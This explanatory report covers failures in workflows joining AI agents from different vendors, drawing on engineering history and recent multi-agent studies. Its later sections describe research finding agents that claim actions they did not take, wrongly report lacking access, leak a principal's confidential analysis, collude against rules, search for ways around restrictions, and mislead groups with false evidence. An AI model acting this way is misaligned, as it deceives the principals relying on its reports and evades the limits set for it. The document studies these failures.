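# Failures when AI agents from different vendors work in one workflow

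## Workflows built from several vendors' agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and have begun to connect them so that one agent's output becomes another's input. These agents may come from different vendors and may act for different organisations. Such a workflow can fail even when every agent in it works, because of the information the agents pass, or fail to pass, to each other.

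The harness is the software that turns a model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts the harness as part of the agent, along with any tools and memory the developer adds. The vendor is the company that builds and updates the agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The vendor and principal are often different. For example, a company that licenses an agent is its principal, but the vendor decides what goes into the next update.

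In a hypothetical purchase, a manufacturer needs 200 pumps delivered by Friday for at most €50,000, and its finance department has to approve the spending. The manufacturer gives the job to vendor A's orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and assembles their results. The orchestrator deals with a supplier's sales agent, built by vendor B, and a haulage company's freight agent, built by vendor D. A payment agent from vendor C moves the money. The manufacturer licenses both the orchestrator and the payment agent, so those two have the same principal. Each transfer of a task or result from one agent to another is a handoff. It happens at an interface, which includes the message format and everything the two sides assume about what the message means.

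The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects an agent to tools and data, such as the manufacturer's stock database. Another open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. An agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of its skills and address, which other agents read so they can delegate tasks to it and collect the results. Before A2A, engineers had to write custom code for each pairing of agents from different frameworks, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the standard. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the requesting agent sees only what the other agent returns, and none of its reasoning, memory or tools.

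### How widely companies use them

Large companies already run agents from several sources. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) describes a survey of 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, conducted in October and November 2025. They reported an average of 12 agents per organisation. About 36% of the agents were prebuilt software products, 34% came embedded in business platforms, and the companies had built the other 30% themselves. Half of the agents worked in isolation. Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that many don't work together. The connected agents may or may not work with agents from other vendors.

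Another survey, Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), found that 57% of more than 500 technical leaders had agents running multi-stage workflows, while 16% had agents running processes across several teams. These figures also don't show how many workflows combined agents from different vendors, since a single vendor's agents can run every stage.

Reid and colleagues asked more directly, in consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that designed coordination between agents was rare as of mid-2026. Coding products do start worker agents for subtasks, but those agents belong to a single product. The Gradient Institute team had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When an agent deals with another company, it usually deals with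 a person there. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate on Walmart's behalf with suppliers' human negotiators. The pump purchase is therefore slightly ahead of common practice.

A2A's promoters describe wider use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and mentions production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. An organisation can support a standard without running a workflow on it, but the Agentic AI Foundation names some real cases. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps on its platform. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can start a message or a call through the assistant. These links join systems from different vendors and owners, though the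 tasks are narrow.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for A2A agents on the public internet. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. This count is a minimum, because a probe of public addresses misses cards shared with partners through a private registry and connections configured by hand. The team also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 of the standard requires, which may have excluded older ones. The count is good evidence that agents seldom find strangers' agents on the open web, but much weaker evidence about private links between companies that already trade with each other.

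### Systems of systems

Engineers had to think about assemblies of independently owned parts long before language models. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two criteria for telling a system of systems from an ordinary large system:

- **Operational independence.** If someone takes the whole apart, each part can still do something useful for its own customers.
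- **Managerial independence.** The parts really do run on their own. Their owners acquired them separately and keep them going for purposes other than the purpose of the whole.

Complexity and geographic spread do not matter on this account. An air defence network qualifies if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate separately. Even a complicated missile does not qualify, because nobody operates its motor or sensor apart from the rest.

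The pump purchase meets both criteria. If the manufacturer withdraws, the sales agent keeps selling to other customers and the freight agent keeps booking other loads. A coding product that starts five worker agents and discards them an hour later meets neither criterion.

Maier also classified systems of systems by how much central direction they have. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, counts three classes, known as directed, collaborative and virtual. Later writers added a fourth, "acknowledged", between the first two. The definitions below follow IEEE's reference page *Systems Of Systems*.

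| Type | Central authority | The pump purchase in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Central management, though the parts keep some operational independence | All four agents belong to divisions of one company, and head office can order changes to any of them |
| Acknowledged | Recognised common objectives, limited authority | The companies join a purchasing programme with a coordinator, and each keeps control of its own agent |
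| Collaborative | Voluntary coordination | The companies agree on how their agents will exchange orders, and any of them can leave |
| Virtual | None | The orchestrator finds an unknown supplier's agent on the web and places an order |

According to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, an article in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes in its parts, whereas in acknowledged and collaborative systems the parts' owners make that decision. The pump purchase has three principals, so it is at most acknowledged, and more likely collaborative. The manufacturer can only send the sales agent an order, not make the supplier change the agent, even though the workflow looks directed because the orchestrator hands out the tasks.

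Even the directed case is less secure with agents than with radars. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, points out that a new model version can fundamentally change how a whole group of agents behaves. A company that owns all four agents might still depend on four vendors' release schedules, and it could then direct the system only as far as its contracts with those vendors allow.

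Maier thought that many problems in such projects came from this kind of mistake. Developers overestimate their control over the system's evolution, so they don't provide a mechanism to secure the properties they need. For Maier, that mechanism was mostly communication standards. When nobody commands the parts, the architect can shape the whole only through the messages the parts exchange, including, at the higher levels, what those messages mean.

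### Three tiers of governance

Maier's types describe authority over the parts. Reid and colleagues sort agent workflows into three tiers by a related measure, the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under *federated governance*, several organisations each govern their own agents within a shared framework, which they either negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, there is no central authority, and agents should by default distrust unknown counterparties until they have been verified. Each arrangement adds risks to those of the one before, so a federated workflow also has all the risks of a workflow governed by one organisation.

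The pump purchase spans more than one of these tiers. The orchestrator and the payment agent are under singular governance because the manufacturer is responsible for both. A standing contract with the supplier and the haulier would put the rest of the workflow under federated governance. If the orchestrator picks a supplier it has never dealt with, and no common rules cover the deal, the link between them is in the open tier.

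The tiers are based on ownership and take little account of vendors. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent, so a company can buy agents from four vendors and stay in the first tier. This is convenient for assigning responsibility, but it means the tiers cannot isolate the effect of mixing vendors.

A workflow can also change tier without anyone deciding to change it. The manufacturer may have set up its orchestrator to deal with a salesperson. If the supplier then replaces the salesperson with an agent, the manufacturer's system includes an agent that the manufacturer does not govern, and its staff may not notice.

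### Emergent failure

An emergent failure is a failure of the whole workflow that testing each agent alone against its own specification could not reveal, even if the tests were complete. It does not have to be surprising or large.

Suppose the sales agent offers 200 pumps when the warehouse holds 140, so Friday's order is short. The whole workflow has failed, but the failure is not emergent, because testing the sales agent against its own stock records would have exposed the fault.

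Now suppose the sales agent correctly quotes €48,500 for the pumps. The orchestrator accepts, as its specification requires for any quote of €50,000 or less. Finance approves. The freight agent correctly charges €2,100 for delivery by Friday. The payment agent pays both invoices because its specification allows any approved invoice up to €50,000. Every agent has met its specification, but the manufacturer has spent €50,600, €600 over the limit. Each of the four agents would have passed a test on its own.

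Whether the overspend counts as emergent depends on how people wrote the specifications. If the orchestrator's specification had set the limit at "€50,000 including freight", a test with a simulated freight invoice would have caught the €600 overspend, and it would count as an ordinary fault in one agent. So failures labelled "emergent" often come from a requirement that nobody assigned to any agent. In this case the manufacturer could add the requirement, because it controls the orchestrator. A requirement that falls between the supplier's agent and the haulier's is harder to assign, because no single company writes both specifications.

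The idea is old in safety engineering. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, cites earlier work showing that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the system. *Risk Analysis Techniques* adds that interaction can make familiar failures more or less frequent as well as create new ones. A fault that appears once in a thousand solo tests and once in ten joint runs doesn't fit the definition neatly, because solo tests can reveal the fault but not how often it will occur in joint runs.

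### The baseline: agents under one owner

Groups of agents often fail even when no vendor boundary is involved. The standard evidence is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven popular frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents, on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes. A language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces, or records of runs. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

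The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as a poorly specified agent role. Others are failures of verification, where no agent properly checks the joint output. The third group, misalignment between agents, accounts for roughly one failure in three. It includes cases where an agent drifts off the task, acts against its own stated reasoning, withholds information another agent needs, or guesses when it should have asked for clarification. These failures all occurred within single frameworks, where the agents had no trouble exchanging messages, so a common message format is not enough to prevent them.

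The rates are out of date, because Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and agents in late 2026 are far more capable. The list of failure modes should stay useful longer than the percentages, although a list based on weak models may overemphasize errors that stronger ones seldom make.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST, which covers systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, with a taxonomy for agents that have separate principals and private information. Some failures occur only when agents have separate principals or private information, and MAST has no counterpart for them. A few of MAST's failure modes also don't apply to these agents. For example, loss of the conversation history presupposes a shared process, so it does not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

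Other failure modes change meaning when agents represent different companies. In MAST, withholding information is a failure, but a supplier's sales agent serves the supplier well by withholding the lowest price the supplier would accept, even if the manufacturer pays more as a result.

Those differences come from having several owners. Having several vendors is a separate factor, and it could make failures more or less likely. Agents from different vendors may never have been designed or tested to work together, which should make misunderstandings more likely. But agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so a second vendor's agent might catch an error that another agent on the same model would repeat. This benefit is probably smaller than it sounds. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong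 answer about 60% of the time. Agents from two vendors may also run on the same commercial model.

MAST cannot settle the question because it did not compare the same teams with and without a change of vendor or owner. Reid and colleagues identify two conditions that become prominent once agents work across organisations. First, each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so neither side can see how the other's agent reached its output. Second, the two sides may use the same field name for different things. In a message from the manufacturer's orchestrator, "deadline: Friday" may mean that the pumps must be on the factory floor by Friday, while the supplier's agent may treat Friday as the day they leave the warehouse.

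## Agents that understand the same message differently

The two readings of "deadline: Friday" are a semantic mismatch: two agents use the same word or data field with different meanings. In the pump purchase, it can develop like this:

1. The orchestrator writes "deadline: Friday" in the order. It does not add "arrival", because a deadline always means arrival in the manufacturer's own records.
2. The order passes every format check. The field exists and holds a valid date.
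3. The supplier's sales agent reads the field as a dispatch date, which is its meaning in the supplier's records. The warehouse can dispatch on Friday, so the agent replies "confirmed".
4. The orchestrator takes the reply to mean arrival on Friday and books fitters for that afternoon.

The pumps leave the warehouse late on Friday and arrive on Monday. Neither agent logs an error, and each has records showing that it did its job. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, since each agent acts on its own interpretation. They also cite a warning from OWASP, a software security organisation, that an attacker could exploit such differences.

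Receiving systems readily accept messages with the wrong meaning. In one test from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of company workflows, agents had to link a knowledge article as "applied". Some used the wrong field name or left the relation out, and the database still created the link, but with the wrong business meaning. Unlike a database, another agent could ask what the sender meant, so part of the question is whether current agents do.

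### When a link between agents is sound

Let G₁ be what agent 1 guarantees about its output, and A₂ what agent 2 assumes about its input. The link from agent 1 to agent 2 is sound only if

G₁ ⇒ A₂

The receiving agent's assumption must be true whenever the sending agent's guarantee is true. When the sales agent replies "confirmed", it guarantees that the pumps will leave the warehouse by Friday, but the orchestrator assumes that they will reach the factory by Friday. If the pumps leave on Friday and arrive on Monday, the guarantee is true and the assumption is false. A format check would not catch this mismatch, because the field holds a valid date on either reading.

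A difference in meaning causes problems only when the receiving agent assumes more than the sending agent guarantees. If the sales agent guaranteed arrival and the orchestrator assumed only dispatch, there would be no error, because pumps that have arrived must have been dispatched. Two agents can therefore use a word differently for years without harm, until a new agent joins and relies on the stricter meaning.

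When agents form a loop, it isn't enough to check that each agent's guarantee implies the next agent's assumption. A guarantee usually depends on the agent's input, so agent 1 promises G₁ only if A₁ holds. In a chain, an engineer can start with the agent whose input comes from outside and work forward, but a loop has no such starting point. Suppose the orchestrator copies the delivery date from the freight agent, which copies it from the sales agent, which copies it from the orchestrator. Each agent guarantees that its date is right if the date it received was right. Every guarantee implies the next assumption, yet all three agents can hold the same wrong date indefinitely.

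Two further conditions fix the loop. At least one agent must get the date from outside the loop, for example from the haulier's booking, and each message must rely only on earlier messages. The first date is then correct, and each later date is correct because it relies on an earlier correct one.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two teams read the same numbers differently. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how they lost it.

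The spacecraft kept its orientation with spinning wheels. It periodically fired small thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. Software on the ground calculated the thrusters' impulse and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigation software read. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. Sunlight kept turning the spacecraft because its single solar array made it lopsided, so the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the small errors built up over nine months.

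For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the file because it had format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied instead on the contractor's e-mails about when firings took place. Engineers fixed the format by April 1999, but the numbers still didn't mean what they were supposed to. Within a week, the navigators could see that the file seemed to understate the firings.

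The navigators raised the discrepancies by e-mail instead of through the project's formal anomaly procedure, and their concerns stayed among working-level staff through the spring and summer. The error was also hard to see from Earth. Navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its signal, which reveals motion only along the line of sight, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of them until long after launch.

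On 8 September the navigators computed a final course correction that should have put the orbiter's closest approach to Mars at 226 km. During the week after the manoeuvre, their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km. An hour before the spacecraft fired its main engine to enter orbit, the estimate was as low as 110 km. The team discussed another correction but had not prepared for one. The signal disappeared on 23 September, 49 seconds earlier than predicted. A later reconstruction put the closest approach at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80 km. On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

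The specification required newton-seconds and the navigators assumed them, but the software used a different unit. Testing that software alone against its specification would have exposed the fault, so the loss was not an emergent failure in the strict sense. The board found no sign that anyone had run an end-to-end test. The two sides already had a shared vocabulary, so agreeing on one would not have saved the mission.

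It is less clear how much the boundary between the organisations contributed. The error passed from one to the other, and the navigators knew too little about a spacecraft that someone else had built. But the board also blamed thin staffing, poor training and a navigation team cut off from its own line management. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the board drew on seven other failure investigations and traced most mission failures and serious errors to broken communication channels or to people not following existing processes, both of which can happen inside a single organisation.

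### Ariane 5 and changed surroundings

A component can also cause a disaster while meeting its specification. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

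One routine in that software was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards, because on Ariane 4 this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought its value was physically limited or had a large safety margin. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value overflowed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The backup unit ran identical software and had already failed in the same way.

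A semantic mismatch then led to the rocket's destruction. The failed unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

The overflow fits the assumption-guarantee condition. The unit's software relied on the assumption that horizontal velocity would stay within a certain range, which Ariane 4's trajectory guaranteed but Ariane 5's did not. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, which also did not state the software's limits. Testing the unit against that specification could not have revealed the problem, so the loss was an emergent failure. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem. The partners ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software stand-ins for the two units.

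Replacing the model behind an agent can also break the link between two agents, even if nothing else in the workflow changes. Suppose the sales agent's old model always included delivery in its quotes, although no specification required this, and the manufacturer set its spending limit accordingly. A new model quotes the pumps alone. The price field is still valid and the quote is correct, but the orchestrator's assumption that the price includes delivery is now wrong. There appears to be no published account of a multi-vendor workflow that failed this way after a model change, so the danger is an inference from older systems.

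### Architectural mismatch

In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe running into hidden assumptions of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University while building Aesop, a system that generates software design tools. They chose four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events and a generator of code for calls between programs. All four were written in C or C++, came with source code and had worked in several earlier projects. The team expected to join them in six months with one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years.

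The packages had seemed to work in initial tests, but they needed major changes before they would work together. One of the worst conflicts was over which package held the main thread of control. The team had to rewrite part of the event mechanism before it could run alongside the graphical toolkit. The result was still slow, and saving a simple diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes at first.

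Garlan and colleagues called the problem *architectural mismatch*. Each part makes assumptions about the system it will join, those assumptions conflict with the assumptions of other parts, and almost nobody writes them down. They sorted the assumptions into four categories:

- **Components:** what infrastructure a part relies on, which part controls the sequence of work, and how other parts will handle its data.
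- **Connectors:** the protocols by which parts interact and the data they exchange.
- **Overall structure:** how the whole system is arranged.
- **Construction:** how developers build and assemble the parts.

The misunderstanding about Friday belongs under connectors. The other categories cover conflicts that even complete, shared definitions of terms would not resolve, such as two packages that are each designed to be in control.

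Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom revisited the problem in *Architectural Mismatch* (2009) and found that common standards and shared environments had removed some of these conflicts. Notations for recording assumptions also existed, but few people used them. The paper concluded that mismatch can arise while a system is running as well as when it is built, because systems increasingly change their parts during operation. An agent workflow changes in this way whenever a vendor ships an update.

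Aesop is only one project, so it cannot show how common such problems are. Lutz's 1993 study of spacecraft software was broader, covering 387 errors found during integration and system testing for Voyager and Galileo. The two leading causes of errors that could have endangered the spacecraft were misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the system and gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed.

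### Agents in split mazes

The parts in all these projects were fixed programs. Language-model agents can describe their own conventions and question each other's, so one might expect them to agree on a common meaning as they work.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on this in *The Collaboration Gap*. Two agents received copies of the same 6×6 maze, each with about half the cells hidden, so that together they had the full map. They had to agree on every move, could use any notation and had at most 50 turns. A separate model extracted the route from the conversation, and the researchers checked it under many possible coordinate systems so that pairs would not lose points for unusual notation.

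Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Sometimes the cause was that the two agents interpreted the same message differently. In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The mismatch didn't show in the opening messages because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. But when they discussed (1,2), the agents meant different squares. Notation wasn't the pair's only problem, since the first agent had also described as open a cell it couldn't see.

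These two agents had the same vendor, the same model and the same goal. None of that gave them a common coordinate system.

The outcome also depended on which agent spoke first. The researchers scored each pair by the share of the distance to the goal it covered, with 1 for a complete solution. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 opened and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened, it tended to set out a coordinate system, state the starting position and ask for the missing cells, but when it responded, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

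A further experiment separated this effect from o3's general ability. Davidson and colleagues let o3 write only the first message, then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. Performance still rose substantially. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have supplied the solution, so most of the benefit probably came from the conventions it set. Bringing o3 in later to rescue two weak models helped less.

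### Different vendors or only different models

Davidson and colleagues also counted disagreements and found that the odds of any conflict were lower between copies of one model than in mixed pairs, with an odds ratio of 0.60. For example, if half of the mixed pairs' conversations contained a conflict, about 38% of the conversations between copies would.

The mixed pairs included different models from the same vendor, so this result can't be attributed to mixing vendors alone. A conflict also means that at least one agent has noticed a difference, which may save the task. Grok-3-mini did well with partners from other companies partly because it challenged their wrong moves. Copies of the same model that seldom disagree may understand each other better, or they may be making the same mistake.

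Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, repeated the idea with 11 models from seven providers and 32 puzzles, including graph and scheduling-style constraint problems as well as grids. They defined the tax as

tax = (score of one agent with all the information) − (score of two agents with half each)

The tax fell steadily as models became more capable. The weakest lost roughly half of their solo success, and even the strongest lost some. Failed conversations tended to go wrong in four ways: an agent stated something that neither side's information supported, did not ask its partner for a missing fact, did not combine the two views before deciding, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Instructions against all four recovered about 38% of the loss, but only 18% without the instruction to ask questions. In a real multi-vendor workflow, each company could give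 such instructions only to its own agents.

In a small but direct comparison between vendors, they paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak OpenAI model, with three stronger partners. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35.

| Partner | Vendor | Two copies of the partner | Mixed pair, partner first | Mixed pair, GPT-4.1-nano first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
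| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The pair from a single vendor did about as well as the other two pairs. Sun and colleagues found no sign of a large effect from mixing vendors, but with only one single-vendor pair, they could not have detected a modest one. The benefit of letting the stronger model speak first did not reappear, so it may depend on the particular models or on the maze task.

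### What the agents should send each other

The October 2026 follow-up to the maze study looked at the content of the messages. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, began with a mathematical example in which bare recommendations carry too little information. Two agents must choose yes or no. Three hidden values, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Agent 1 sees b₁ and b₃, while agent 2 sees b₂. The probability that "yes" is correct is

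p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

If the agents exchange only "yes" or "no", every message repeats the sign of b₁, because agent 2 knows nothing strong enough to reverse it. The final answer is the less likely one in a quarter of cases, when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message adds one term, and the agents reach p after three messages.

This works only if both agents mean the same thing by a probability. An agent is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70%. An overconfident agent might be right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%. The reported number still passes any range check, and a receiver that takes it at face value makes the same kind of error as the orchestrator that mistook dispatch for arrival.

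Shi and colleagues found this problem in four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-5.4. Asking the models to state probabilities helped little or not at all. The team trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct each model's stated probabilities, and the rate of solved mazes at least doubled after four rounds of messages. Some of that gain was specific to the task, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the program learned little more than this pattern, but for GPT-5 it did slightly better than a simple rule based on the pattern.

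They also let two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, pass on their full responses in ordinary language. Their success rate was close to zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. The follow-up used short exchanges and counted only complete solutions, so this rate isn't comparable with the scores in the original study. Still, using a newer model did not remove the problem. The follow-up included no pairs from different vendors, and none of these maze and puzzle experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend that Sun and colleagues found continues, those models should lose less, but how much less is unknown.

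A correction like this also applies only to the model it was made for. If a vendor replaced that model, the same "90%" could mean something else, and the other companies would need new results to find out.

### Misunderstandings in mixed teams

Another October 2026 study compared teams built on one model with mixed teams. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question over more than one round and still got it wrong. The questions covered fields including medicine, finance, coding and ethics. Their taxonomy has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. One debate can fall into several categories.

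Among the failed debates, teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures of recovery. Pitre and colleagues suggest that identical agents coordinate easily but share blind spots. The easy coordination is consistent with the lower rate of conflict between copies in the mazes. Because the comparison covers only failed debates, it does not show that either kind of team fails more often. The agents were also open-weight models inside one experimental system, with no separate owners or independently built harnesses, so the result is more about mixed models than mixed vendors.

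Differences of interpretation were among the easier errors to correct once the agents were talking. A wrong framing of the question was much harder to correct, and it persisted through the discussion in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Recovery failures of some kind appeared in about 95% of the failed debates. The agents often had a correction or a better answer available and did not use it.

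## Agents that accept each other's claims without checking

A message can be false even when two agents agree on what it means. For example, a sales agent reports 200 pumps in stock when the warehouse holds 140. The orchestrator places the order, the freight agent books a lorry big enough for 200, and the payment agent pays for all of them. Only the sales agent made a mistake, but the manufacturer buying the pumps loses money because no other agent asked for the stock record.

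Signatures and signed agent cards establish who sent a claim, but that helps little when the sender may be wrong, as *PCM* (2026), a proposal for attaching proof to agents' messages, points out. If an agent accepts a false claim at one handoff, the claim becomes a premise for every later agent. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of agents that had to piece together facts from evidence split among them. Honest groups succeeded, but a single deceptive agent with key evidence could mislead the group, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating its false evidence after it had left.

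### Agents with private files and separate principals

The largest study of such failures is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, which a team from Salesforce and several universities published in October 2026. No agent could complete the task alone. Each had private instructions from its own principal and ran in its own container, an isolated computing environment with its own files, tools and credentials. Agents could not open each other's files, but they could look each other up in a directory and exchange messages. A lead agent filed the final result.

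The team recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Nearly half the scenarios were legal drafting tasks in which all the agents wanted the same outcome. The agents' interests partly conflicted in others, such as software releases and security incidents. In sales and contract negotiations, their interests were opposed.

The researchers scored each run at three layers:

- **Environment:** what the logs show that each agent actually did.
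- **Outcome:** whether the filed result was correct, judged by a rubric, a database check or an exact match.
- **Conduct:** whether each agent's messages were honest and served its own principal.

They could use the first layer to check statements such as "I have no access" against the container's records. They derived 20 failure modes in four groups from the traces.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
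| Discovery and delegation | The lead never contacts an agent that has needed material; an agent contacts others only when the task wording points to them; an agent wrongly concludes that it lacks an ability; an agent asks for input and doesn't use it; a delegated task drops or changes a limit |
| Grounding and consistency | An agent asks another to analyse files that only the asker has; the lead files before a contacted agent has replied; an agent reports a document as missing without asking the agent that has it; two parties file conflicting records; nobody can trace a filed action back to its authorisation |
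| Verification | An agent never rechecks a claim; it treats a report of evidence as the evidence; it notices a contradiction and carries on regardless; it has all the facts that reveal a contradiction but doesn't draw the conclusion |
| Conduct and fidelity | An agent claims to have done something it didn't do; it discloses its principal's private information; it follows a private instruction against the evidence; it colludes against the rules; it searches for a way around a restriction; it acts on an approval outside its valid dates |

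Five of the 20 failures, including not rechecking a claim, appear in much the same form in MAST. Seven, including collusion and conflicting records, have no counterpart there.

### What the agents checked

No agent in the traces re-fetched or re-queried a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents occasionally redid a calculation.

One task asked who won the 2026 World Cup final, which took place after the models' training data ended. In one run, the only agent that could reach the web found its built-in fetch tool blocked. It told the lead that it had no access without trying a shell command, and the team scored zero. In another run, an agent with the same kind of access used a shell command and reported that Spain had won.

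The agents' isolation partly explains this result. Many claims were about files that only the other agent could open, so the receiving agent could only have asked for the document, consulted someone else or refused to rely on the claim.

Agents also failed to act on contradictions they had found. In a shopping scenario, one agent was trying to buy eight tents for its principal. The merchant's agent replied that only two display units were left and that the rest depended on a factory restock. The shopper's agent objected that the merchant's public shipping board listed a carton of the same tent due to leave the warehouse well before the deadline. The shopper's agent asked for the stock count, but when the merchant's agent refused, it gave up the purchase, although the warehouse had 40 tents. The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter likewise noticed a discrepancy but reported it only informally.

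Agents did check claims when a scenario's rules required it. In one software release, the releasing agent had to compare each submitted model file numerically with a reference. It rejected the first submission and approved a later one that matched.

An agent also can't check a claim against a record if it doesn't look for the agent that holds it. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assignment named the documents that other agents held. Naming them prompted the lead to send messages, but without the names, leads often contacted nobody, even though the directory listed every agent. One lead working on a fee letter reported that a commitment letter was unavailable. It had never contacted three of the other agents, and one of them had the letter. The result still scored 0.74 out of 1.

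Outcome scores also did not reflect some worse conduct. In one scenario, a customer and its service provider negotiated compensation for outages. The provider's agent had instructions to keep its analysis of the causes confidential, but to justify refusing one credit, it told the customer's agent that the customer's own traffic had caused a maintenance overrun. Both agents then filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks, and only the separate conduct score reflected the disclosure.

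### Which runs mixed vendors

The team used three kinds of agent: Claude Code with Anthropic's models, Codex with OpenAI's, and Cursor with xAI's Grok 4.6. The published transcripts show which agent sent each message, so readers can tell some of the mixed runs from the others.

| Mixed vendors | One vendor's agents only |
|---|---|
| World Cup question | $24,000 settlement (Claude Code) |
| Updating a company's production records | Tent purchase (Codex) |
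| Release of a trained model | Escrow dispute (Codex) |
| Vehicle market | At least one security incident (Codex) |
| Some legal tasks | Other legal tasks |

Mixing vendors can't have caused the leak in the settlement or made the shopper's agent give up on the tents, because in each case the same vendor built both agents. These failures came from separate principals and private information, or from weaknesses that any group of agents could have.

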